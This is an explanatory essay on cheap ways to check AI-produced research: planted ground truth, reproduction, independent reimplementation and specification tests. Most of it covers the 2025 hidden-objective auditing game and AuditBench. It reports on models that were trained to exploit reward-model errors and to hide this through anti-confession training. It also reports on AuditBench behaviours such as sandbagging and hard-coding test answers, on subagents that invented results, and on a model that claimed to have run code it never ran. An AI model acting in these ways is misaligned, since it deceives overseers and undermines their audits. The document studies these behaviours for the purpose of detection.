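# Planted ground truth and independent reimplementation as cheap checks on AI research

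## What checking a result costs and four ways to lower it

AI agents are language models that plan a task, run programs and act on the output with little supervision. In research, they now write code, run experiments and analyse data faster than people can decide whether the results are right. The verification cost of a result is the human time, computing and money needed to make that decision. Four techniques, most of them older than language models, can lower it. Researchers can plant a known answer in a test system and see whether a method finds it, reproduce an established result before they trust a new one, compare programs that different authors wrote separately from the same description, or write tests in advance that specify what a correct program must do.

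In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in a single repository, as Eigner, Süli and Hollós note in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Most experimental work has no equivalent of Lean. In the project behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents produced candidate results faster than the researchers could assess them. The paper also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Among respondents whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Outsiders also often lack the material they need to check a result. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their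 code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

### An agent-written alignment experiment

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent a question from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The question was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show, which affect, among other things, how readily a model cheats on its tasks. The agent had to find out whether one can break a persona into traits, then measure and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had already answered this question in a paper that was not yet public. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credits and rented graphics processors.

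It did all the engineering without human help. It fine-tuned open models towards five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious, technical) and treated the change in weights as a direction for that trait. It reported that repeated runs for one trait gave more similar directions than runs for different traits.

The original study's researchers reviewed the result as they would a conference submission and gave it 2 out of 6, a rejection. Their main complaint about measurement was circularity. The agent had trained the model on text full of words associated with a trait, then scored the trait by the share of generated words that appeared on a list of such words. The five traits looked hand-picked, and the findings did not extend to a set of ten. The agent had compared its directions with random ones but not with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, another control the reviewers wanted.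 The team running the evaluation read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no significant reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In five cases across their runs, a subordinate agent had invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge had caught it each time.

A careful human check of this one experiment therefore involves at least the following work:

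- picking out the central claims and finding the runs that support each one;
- reading the code to see whether it does what the paper describes;
- reading the logs for invented, altered or omitted results;
- rerunning the script that regenerates the reported numbers;
- deciding whether the word-list score measures the trait or only the vocabulary;
- deciding whether the traits, training texts and controls can carry the conclusion.

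Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, gives a similar general list and adds that every verifier has to repeat the work. An author works out the structure of an argument once, but each reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct that structure from the prose. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because in-depth grading takes days of an expert's time. We can't learn much about how often agents fail from two papers whose reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the reviews do show where the experts' time goes. The decisive objections to the persona paper concerned its purpose, design and writing, and a perfect rerun would have exposed none of them.

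### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things that "result" can mean. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what somebody ran, such as a script, a simulation or a formal theorem. The verdict is the tool's output about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artefact. It can't ensure that the artefact matches the claim, because it is given only somebody's translation of the claim. In the persona experiment, the claim was about verbosity but the artefact counted listed words, so the claim could be unsupported even if the count was flawless.

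In their own small test, they ran three mathematical tools on the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. Two of the tools refuted the statement when 0.37 was taken as an exact value and proved it when 0.37 was taken as a rounded one, and only its author knows which was meant.

Code can reproduce a report's numbers without doing what the report describes. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 188 code repositories that an automated research system had produced, each with a report, and could audit 96 of them. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 cases, but in eight of those it did something different from what the report described. Across all 96, the most frequent faults were algorithms that differed substantively from their descriptions (10 cases) and test data or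 answers leaking into training or tuning (7). Reports by human authors have this problem too. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), one agent recalculated a table from the supplied data and got the printed values, then noticed that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

A failed check is also limited as evidence. Shen and colleagues describe an audit in which a repository's code produced an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the full method could not run and the lower score was not evidence against it.

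### Four designs

Each design supplies an oracle, which is what testers call the source of the correct output in a comparison. A machine can then use the oracle to do part of the checking that the expert did by reading.

**Planted ground truth** is a fact, behaviour or error that researchers deliberately put into a test system so that they know the right answer in advance. They can then score any number of methods on this testbed, which may be a model, dataset or program. For instance, they could train one model to be verbose and leave an identical copy unchanged. A persona measure that fails to distinguish the two should not be used on a third model. Some agent-assisted studies already do this on a small scale. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) required every analysis script to run on positive and negative controls, which are cases with and without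 a known effect, before it was used on the real results.

**Reproduction first** means that the agent must reproduce an established result with its own set-up before anyone looks at its new one. The published figure is the oracle, and a mismatch suggests wrong data, a misread setting or a broken installation. The persona agent reported that its fine-tuning produced no harmful behaviour, and a reviewer suspected that its small training sets were largely responsible. If the agent had first tried and failed to reproduce a published case of such behaviour, everyone would have known to give the null result little weight.

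**Comparison of independent implementations** uses two or more programs written from the same description without reference to each other. Running them on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement is called differential testing. One of the programs may be a reference implementation, an existing program whose output the testers take as correct. In the other study that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the agent wrote its own version of D3M, a published method for detecting harmful changes in a model's input data, and reported beating it. The reviewer asked why the agent had not used the public code, or at least compared its version with it. Eigner and colleagues' statistics tool runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the outputs number by number. Separately written programs can still go wrong on the same input, which is called a common-mode failure and makes their agreement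 weaker evidence.

**Specification tests** are executable tests, written or approved by a person, that state what the program must do. For the word-list score, one test could require that a ten-word text with three listed words scores 0.3. Another could require an error message, rather than a score of zero, for an empty text. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) similarly checked AI-written analysis code against hand-calculated reference values. The agent cannot see held-out tests while it works, which makes it harder to fit the program to the tests instead of the task. Even a good test suite can still pass wrong code.

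Planting a trait tests the claim most directly, because it checks whether a measure responds to the trait, not just whether the arithmetic is right. How well the result generalizes depends on how closely the planted trait resembles one that arose on its own.

### A small cost model

Suppose a study takes m hours to make and then v hours to check. If an agent cuts the making time to zero but the checking time stays the same, the whole process becomes at most (m + v)/v times faster. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human effort in AI-assisted work.

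The hours below are illustrative. If a result takes 40 hours to produce and 10 to check, automating production makes the whole process at most 50/10, or 5 times, as fast. Also cutting the check to 2 hours raises the limit to 50/2, or 25 times. If a person still spends 40 hours on production, the shorter check gives a speedup of only 50/42, or about 1.2 times, so faster checking helps mainly once production is fast. The limit can be much lower than 5 when production takes a smaller share of the total time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI in hardware design, supposes that generating a design takes only a fifth of the total. A generator 20 times faster then speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235.

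Checking may also take longer when an agent produces the work. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the logic that a writer learns while writing. If v rises from 10 hours to 15, the limit of 5 drops to 3.3. One AI-assisted proof is qualitatively consistent with this. The log in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) shows that about 12.5 of 64 hours of model time went to verification, and asking models to criticise the proof still did not catch every error. The paper concludes that human effort mostly moved from producing arguments to verifying them.

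A cheap check has costs of its own. Somebody must build the testbed or write the tests, a fixed cost F that n results share. Each run costs c, and a share r of the results still goes to full human review. The cost per checked result is then

F/n + c + r·v

If a testbed takes 130 hours to set up and half an hour per run, and 30% of results go on to a 10-hour full review, then the average over 200 results is 0.65 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.15 hours each, compared with 10 hours if every result gets a full review. Over 20 results the average is 6.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 10 hours, so the testbed saves nothing, and for a single experiment it takes far more time than it saves. With many results, the set-up time per result becomes very small and r·v dominates, so a design that leaves most results in need of an expert saves little, however quickly it runs. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, reaches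 a related conclusion that when verifying takes much more work than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the verifiers can get through.

### What a pass is worth

The cost formula leaves out the false pass, a wrong result that the check accepts. How many there are depends on the check and also on how many results were wrong to begin with. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of results are wrong, that the check misses 20% of the wrong ones, and that it rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 results:

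| | Wrong | Right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 665 | 725 |
| Rejected | 240 | 35 | 275 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passed result is wrong is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.725 ≈ 0.083

About 8% of the passed results are still wrong, compared with 30% before the check. If 60% of a batch is wrong to begin with, the same check leaves 24% of the passed results wrong. The 30% review share used above also comes from the table. An expert reviews the 275 rejected results, plus 25 drawn at random from the passes to see whether the check is still working.

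Shen and colleagues built an automated auditor, ReAgent, whose results are close to these invented numbers. They compared its reading of the code with a manual audit, and their published rates imply that it flagged 23 of the 28 repositories with an inconsistency and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 without one. It passed the other 57, and 5 of those passes (about 9%) were false. An older method they tested for comparison missed none of the inconsistent repositories, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96, so it would save almost no review.

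*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets the target of rejecting as many invalid results as possible while keeping the share of valid results rejected below a small fixed tolerance. The checks are strict because agents build on their own output, so a false lemma that gets through can invalidate everything derived from it.

Measuring both error rates requires good and bad cases whose answers are already known. The AI reviewer that the persona agent consulted never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But both papers in the study were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record.

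### Error seeding and the LIGO envelope

Software testers adopted planting in the 1970s, calling it error seeding. They put errors into a program, tested it, and used the share of planted errors they found to estimate how many natural ones remained. Suppose they plant 20 errors and find 15, or three quarters, along with 6 natural errors. If those 6 are also three quarters of the natural errors, the program had 6/0.75 = 8, and about 2 remain. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives a larger example, in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. By the same calculation, the program had 300 natural faults, and 81 are still hidden.

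The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the natural errors in the first example were only half as easy to find, the 6 found would be 37.5% of 16, and 10 would remain instead of 2. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. The experimenters made 408 versions with one planted error each and recorded how long each version ran before it failed. Overall, planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find, but difficulty varied within a single type of error, and planted errors occasionally corrected natural ones. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumptions behind the estimate "troubling" but still prefers the estimate to a guess. For the related practice of making small deliberate changes to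 a program, it advises avoiding changes that nearly every test would catch, since finding those reveals nothing about the tests.

Physicists have used planting to test an entire research organisation, including its members' judgement. LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, searches for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Before the first detection, the analysts at LIGO and its European partner Virgo agreed that a few colleagues might secretly add one or more fake signals to the data, or none. A sealed envelope would hold the answer until the analysis was complete. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* reports that a strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010, apparently from the constellation Canis Major. The teams calculated that noise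 would produce such a signal by chance about once in 7,000 years, wrote a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. When they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011, they learned that the signal had been planted.

Six months of work by hundreds of scientists is a lot for one planted case, but it tested steps that no automatic comparison can, from the first alert to the decision to publish. The possibility that an event was fake also changed how people worked. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe a scientist torn between staying up all night for a possible Nobel Prize and getting some sleep because the event was probably planted.

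The planted answer had faults too. According to the envelope, the signal came from a neutron star merging with a black hole, well away from Canis Major, whereas the analysis had indicated two black holes. Within hours the LIGO Scientific Collaboration traced the difference to two bugs in the software that had added the signal: an outdated model of the waves and a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both, their methods recovered the right values. Anyone who had scored the analysis against the envelope without checking the injection software would have blamed the analysts for the software's errors.

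## Language models with planted behaviours: AuditBench

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. The test was similar to the one LIGO had run on its detectors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the exercise as practice for alignment audits, which investigate whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

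The objective involved reward models. Instead of having people score every answer a chatbot gives in training, developers train a reward model to predict the scores, and then train the chatbot on these predictions. The predictions contain errors, which the chatbot can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, for example that reward models favour recipes with chocolate even where chocolate makes no sense, and that they penalise answers advising the user to see a doctor. The researchers generated paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that presented the errors as established facts, and continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide this when questioned.

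The researchers left five errors out of the final stage to check what they had planted. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have had no reason to exploit the other five, but this model exploited them too. When a prompt contained a news article about a newly invented error of reward models, the model also tended to exploit that error, more than when the article described the preferences of, say, mathematicians. The researchers concluded that they had planted a general objective.

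Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was synthetic. All three found the objective by finding those documents. A single researcher on one team did it in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Another team used the same tool and took 31 researcher-hours. The third team had agreed not to use it and took 10 researcher-hours. Its members forced the model to begin its answers with the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, noticed that the continuations kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study, and worked out what to search for in the data. A fourth team, which could only query the model, worked for more than 70 researcher-hours and never found the objective.

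The four audits of this one model took over 112 researcher-hours in total, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. The teams also differed in size and background, so their times are weak evidence about which technique works best. The model also carried accidental clues. The team without autoencoders first found the synthetic documents by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name the text-generating model had used for far too many fictional people. Marks and colleagues think the team would have found the documents within minutes anyway, since it was about to search for "reward model", but a real audit would not offer such a shortcut.

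### From 14 behaviours to 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an agent and the single model with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily peppier, appear in almost any conversation. Others need a trigger. One model praises every proposal from people who say they work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another invents references when asked for sources on AI safety, and a third favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

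For each of the 14 behaviours, the researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it. This produced 56 models, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

**Transcript training** teaches the target to imitate the assistant in example conversations. The researchers told a Claude model to act out the behaviour and collected 3,000 conversations that showed it. They then added 3,000 ordinary ones so that the target would behave normally most of the time.

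**Synthetic-document training** uses text about the behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers generated 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which scientists caught PRISM-4 behaving that way. The trained model takes on the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4. This adapts the method Marks and colleagues used with their fictional Oxford study.

Many of the resulting models stated their hidden behaviour when prompted. In a March 2026 post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that transcript-trained models made such confessions on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. The gap is unsurprising, because the documents describe the behaviour explicitly and the conversations do not. A model that conceals something on purpose would be harder to audit, so the researchers built an automatic interrogator to extract confessions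 and had another model rewrite them into answers that revealed nothing.

They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For the other half they used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples together. The rewritten answers were the good examples and the original confessions were the bad ones. KTO reduced confessions further, to about 1% for transcript-trained models and 2% for document-trained ones. Both kinds of training also included demonstrations of the planted behaviour, to keep the model from losing it along with the confessions.

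### Checking that the behaviours are there

A testbed is only useful if its models have the behaviours planted in them. To check this, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios per model, meant to bring out its planted behaviour. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. All 56 models gave more responses scoring 5 or higher than the original Llama did.

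Beating the original model is a fairly weak requirement. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter one before using the benchmark in their own work. They tested 13 of the smaller versions that the AuditBench team had built from Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. They registered two criteria in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to triggering prompts, and it had to exceed the original Qwen by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included the models with flattery, self-promotion and the pro-Russian slant.

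A model that fails this test may still have the behaviour. Kane and colleagues used their own prompts and a different grader, and an untrained model that already flatters people leaves little room for a 20-point margin. The AuditBench agent easily found flattery and self-promotion in the larger Llama versions just by chatting with them. The result still matters to anyone scoring a tool on the Qwen models, because a tool gets the same zero for missing a behaviour that seldom appears, even when triggered, as for missing a blatant one.

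The AuditBench team also found a fault like the one that spoiled LIGO's envelope. They had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the target finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from KTO-trained models. The cause was a bug in the training data, where about 11% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. In the worst affected model, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

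Without the scan, an audit tool's score could have risen or fallen for reasons unrelated to the planted behaviours. The scan took little human effort because a model did the reading, though someone first had to think of looking for side effects.

### The agent and its score

The auditor in AuditBench is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It is told that PRISM-4 has a planted quirk and that its job is to find it. In every run, the agent can chat with the target over several turns and set its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, the agent also gets one extra tool. The remaining configuration, which has no extra tool, is the baseline.

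The tools fall into three groups. **Black-box tools** change how the agent queries the target. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer, user sampling makes the target write the user's side of the conversation, and text completion makes it continue a text that isn't part of a conversation. Petri, an existing auditing program, supplies summaries of its earlier conversations with the target. **White-box tools** read or alter the target's internal activity. They include sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activity in words) and steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activity to push the target towards, for example, honesty. **Scaffolded tools** add a helper model to prefilling, user sampling and text completion, which writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time for the agent.

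The agent keeps a log and works until it has generated 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Tool output does not count towards the limit. The agent then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the guesses with the true description and marks the run a success if any of them captures the behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target and each configuration.

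That makes 13 × 56 × 16 = 11,648 audits. At 90 minutes each, the time the fastest researcher took in the 2025 game, they would take a person about 17,500 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work. That researcher also had the training data, which the agent does not. The automatic grader replaces the people who, in 2025, read each team's report and compared it with the hidden answer. Someone who invents a new auditing tool, possibly with an AI agent's help, can therefore test it, and retest it after every change, without asking an expert to judge each audit.

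Sheshadri and colleagues still found full agent runs too computationally expensive for day-to-day tuning of the tools, so they tuned them with quicker tests on 12 of the models. All 12 came from the half with supervised training against confession and also appear in the final results, which may slightly overstate the tools' performance on that half.

Because an auditor gets ten guesses, the success rate is higher than the chance that its top guess is correct. Wrong guesses carry no penalty. If every list contained ten guesses and at most one was right, a 58% success rate would mean that about one guess in 17 was correct, and a person acting on the lists would have to investigate the other 16. An agent that knows the alignment literature might well list sycophancy or self-promotion before interacting with the target. The grader's instructions to reject vague descriptions limit this, but a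 lenient or strict grader would shift every success rate. Comparisons between tools are less affected, since the grader and the number of guesses are the same for all of them.

AuditBench's score also cannot measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model, because every target has one and the agent is told so. If the agent reports a real fault that Llama had before the planting, the grader counts the guess as wrong. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often the agent misses faults and how often it reports them in clean models, as in the earlier table of passes and rejections. AuditBench estimates only the first rate.

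### Success rates

Averaged over all 56 models, the main results were as follows.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

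Success rates differed widely among the four kinds of training, which the averages don't show. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models given supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% on those trained with KTO instead. Because the four groups are equal in size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies that the agent succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. Nearly all of the tool's advantage over plain chat therefore comes from the document-trained models.

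This is plausibly because text completion has the target continue a document, and these targets learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents. Given the start of a memo or a report, such a model may reproduce the sort of text it was trained on, including a description of its own quirk. If so, the tool is partly recovering the training data, which is useful to an auditor only if real problems also enter models through text that describes them.

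The average over all tools was 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest group, compared with 51.3% in the easiest group. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 14 models and 16 runs each, a rate near 22% has a standard error of about 2.8 points even if all runs are independent, so these small gains could easily be noise.

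White-box tools show the same pattern on a smaller scale. They raised the agent's success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on KTO-trained models. This is somewhat surprising, because the training against confession used only conversations, so tools that bypass the conversation might be expected to hold up better. The result is weaker evidence against reading a model's internals in general than against the specific white-box tools tested.

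Results for individual models can differ widely from the averages. On the easiest training set-up, the agent uncovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. Sparse autoencoders helped because they listed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. This model was among the 12 used for tuning, so its results are somewhat weaker evidence. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers, which was not used for tuning, in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training. When asked to write a user's message, the target wrote as users who introduced themselves as Anthropic staff, and the agent then tried introducing itself the same way.

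### Good tools that do not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an agent. In one test, they passed a tool's output directly to a model that made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a model that knew the behaviour judged whether individual pieces of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests made no difference to the agent's performance or made it worse. The authors call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

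The simplest is that the agent may never use the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion. The scaffolded version used the same underlying technique and reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained models. On those behaviours, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often made the target start with words it would probably have produced anyway.

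Distraction does more damage. A target steered towards honesty often admits to faults it does not have, and the agent uses up its budget investigating them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and agents that read its summaries queried the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used their queries to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent's successes in 64 runs rose from 17 to 41 on the model that defers to mistaken users, but fell from 60 to 37 on the model that withholds help out of concern for animals.

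In other runs, the agent sees the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. For the model that hard-codes answers to impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder listed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model explicitly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent diagnosed sycophancy.

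In a quick test of a tool, a judge who already knows the planted behaviour only has to recognise that a piece of output fits it, which is much easier than working out the behaviour from the output. A developer who relied on these tests would have expected benefits that the full audits did not show. The size of the gap between quick tests and full audits surely depends on the agent, though. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less scaffolding, and Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest investigator available.

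### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to testbeds like AuditBench is that planting a behaviour in a model leaves traces that a natural problem would not. When developers train a model on a narrow set of texts, its internal activity shifts even on unrelated input. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activity between a trained model and the original model on ordinary text. An agent given that average could infer the subject of the training far better than agents that could only prompt the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues argued that narrowly trained models are therefore unrealistic targets for audits.

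The trace is visible in the model's outputs too, as Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) showed in *Diff Mining*. A language model gives every possible next token v a score, or logit, after each context x. Their method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text and subtracts:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original

At each position it records the tokens with the largest increases, then ranks them by how often it recorded them across the whole text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, words such as "cake" and "culinary" rank near the top, even though the web text is unrelated to baking. An auditor can use this list to decide what to ask about next.

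Mixing ordinary text into the training to remove the trace makes a testbed harder for particular tools, but doesn't necessarily make it realistic. Minder and colleagues found that the mixing made their own method less effective. But when Kocher and colleagues added up to two parts of ordinary text for every part of planted material, their method still found more relevant words than the older one at every ratio.

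Sheshadri and colleagues knew of the objection and answered it by varying the training, so that the benchmark would expose a tool that works only on models trained in one way. Training did make a difference, with an average success rate in the easiest group more than twice that in the hardest. Varying it is a good safeguard against choosing a tool that exploits a single planting method, but a less convincing defence of the success rates, since all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes made by adding small sets of weights to the same original model. They concede that behaviours which arise more diffusely may be harder to find, and that nobody knows which of the four set-ups best resembles a future model with a real problem.

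Later comparisons of models support both the objection and the reply. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a method that takes the difference between the weight matrices of a trained model and its original and splits it into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method keeps only the largest part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and discards the rest. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports substantial gains over earlier tools on AuditBench's document-trained models. Much of the planted behaviour in those models must therefore lie along a single direction in the weights, which is the kind of concentrated trace that critics had in mind. On transcript-trained models, however, the same method stayed close to the baseline. A benchmark made only of document-trained models would have given the method an excellent score without revealing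 this weakness.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closer to testing the objection directly. They took hundreds of models with known planted behaviours and trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that makes each of them describe its own behaviour. Attached to a model outside the training set, the adapter often produces a correct description there as well. With its help the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. (The current AuditBench results put the best of the older tools at 58.0%, so that lead may have shrunk to almost nothing.)

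Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two AuditBench behaviours, favouritism towards Anthropic researchers and hard-coded test cases. When a model acquired the behaviour after the adapter was trained, the adapter elicited a correct description in 22% of responses for one behaviour and 26% for the other. The researchers then used the AuditBench model itself as the starting point, so the behaviour was present in every model the adapter trained on and was never among those the adapter was trained to report. The rates fell to 8% and 10%, compared with zero without the adapter. The adapter still helped, but it lost well over half its effect when the behaviour no longer stood out as a recent change. A fault that a model picks up early in its training, before anyone saves a clean copy for comparison, would probably resemble this harder case.

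A benchmark without clean models can miss reports of behaviours that a model doesn't have. In the same work, Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately perform badly on tests of ability. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models, none of which sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such report raises the probability that a given model does to only about 19%. AuditBench's scoring would not penalise these false reports as long as the true behaviour was among the ten guesses.

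Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find than a natural one, so the AuditBench rates are not necessarily an upper limit. Marks and colleagues point out that their training taught the model to hide its objective, which may be unrealistic, and KTO thoroughly trained half of the AuditBench models to withstand interrogation. Released models have many faults that they were never trained to hide, and which go unnoticed because nobody has tried the right prompt.

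Kane and colleagues tested whether a method that works on planted behaviours also works on faults of this natural kind. They briefly fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should need less training to show it openly. To measure this, they divided the behaviour score reached with the restricted training by the score reached when all the adjustable weights could change. The method distinguished the untrained Qwen from all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. The AuditBench part took about 72 hours on a graphics processor.

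They then tested the method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed-sounding answers after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6 35B sometimes reports having run code that it did not run. The method picked out both. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, Qwen reached 64% of its full score for fabricated code runs and 0% for two control behaviours, which were lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs.

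This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours can carry over to unplanted ones, but it covers only two behaviours, and Kane and colleagues do not give error rates for the method. The method's settings carried over less well. For most of the models in which they had planted behaviours themselves, freeing 3–10% of the weights gave the clearest separation. The AuditBench models required 10–20%, and distinguishing Gemma from two models that do not produce such distressed answers required 15–25%. Someone who had chosen the setting using only the first group might have missed Gemma's distressed answers.

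The method also needs examples of the behaviour it is looking for, whereas the AuditBench agent is not told what the behaviour is. To score the method on natural behaviours, Kane and colleagues already had to know which models had them. For Qwen, they relied on other researchers' large automated search over prompts, and the two control behaviours count as absent only because that search did not find them.

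Researchers avoid that expense each time they reuse planted models. Kane and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues both tested new methods on the existing AuditBench models and on models they had trained themselves. *WaXup* (2026), which tries to improve trained self-description, uses the Qwen versions as its larger test. Its experiments also showed a risk in training on planted models. When given 520 of them, the standard training method soon began to memorise the individual models, which does not help with models it has never seen.

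## Artificial data with known features: testing sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders helped auditors find planted behaviours in the 2025 auditing game and in some AuditBench runs. That doesn't show that the features the autoencoders list are the ones the audited model uses. To test this, researchers build artificial model activity out of features they chose, then check whether an autoencoder finds them.

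### What a sparse autoencoder is meant to find

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry often responds to many unrelated things, so reading individual entries explains little. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation is the sum of a few such directions. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many thousands if they overlap slightly. Researchers call this overlapping arrangement superposition.

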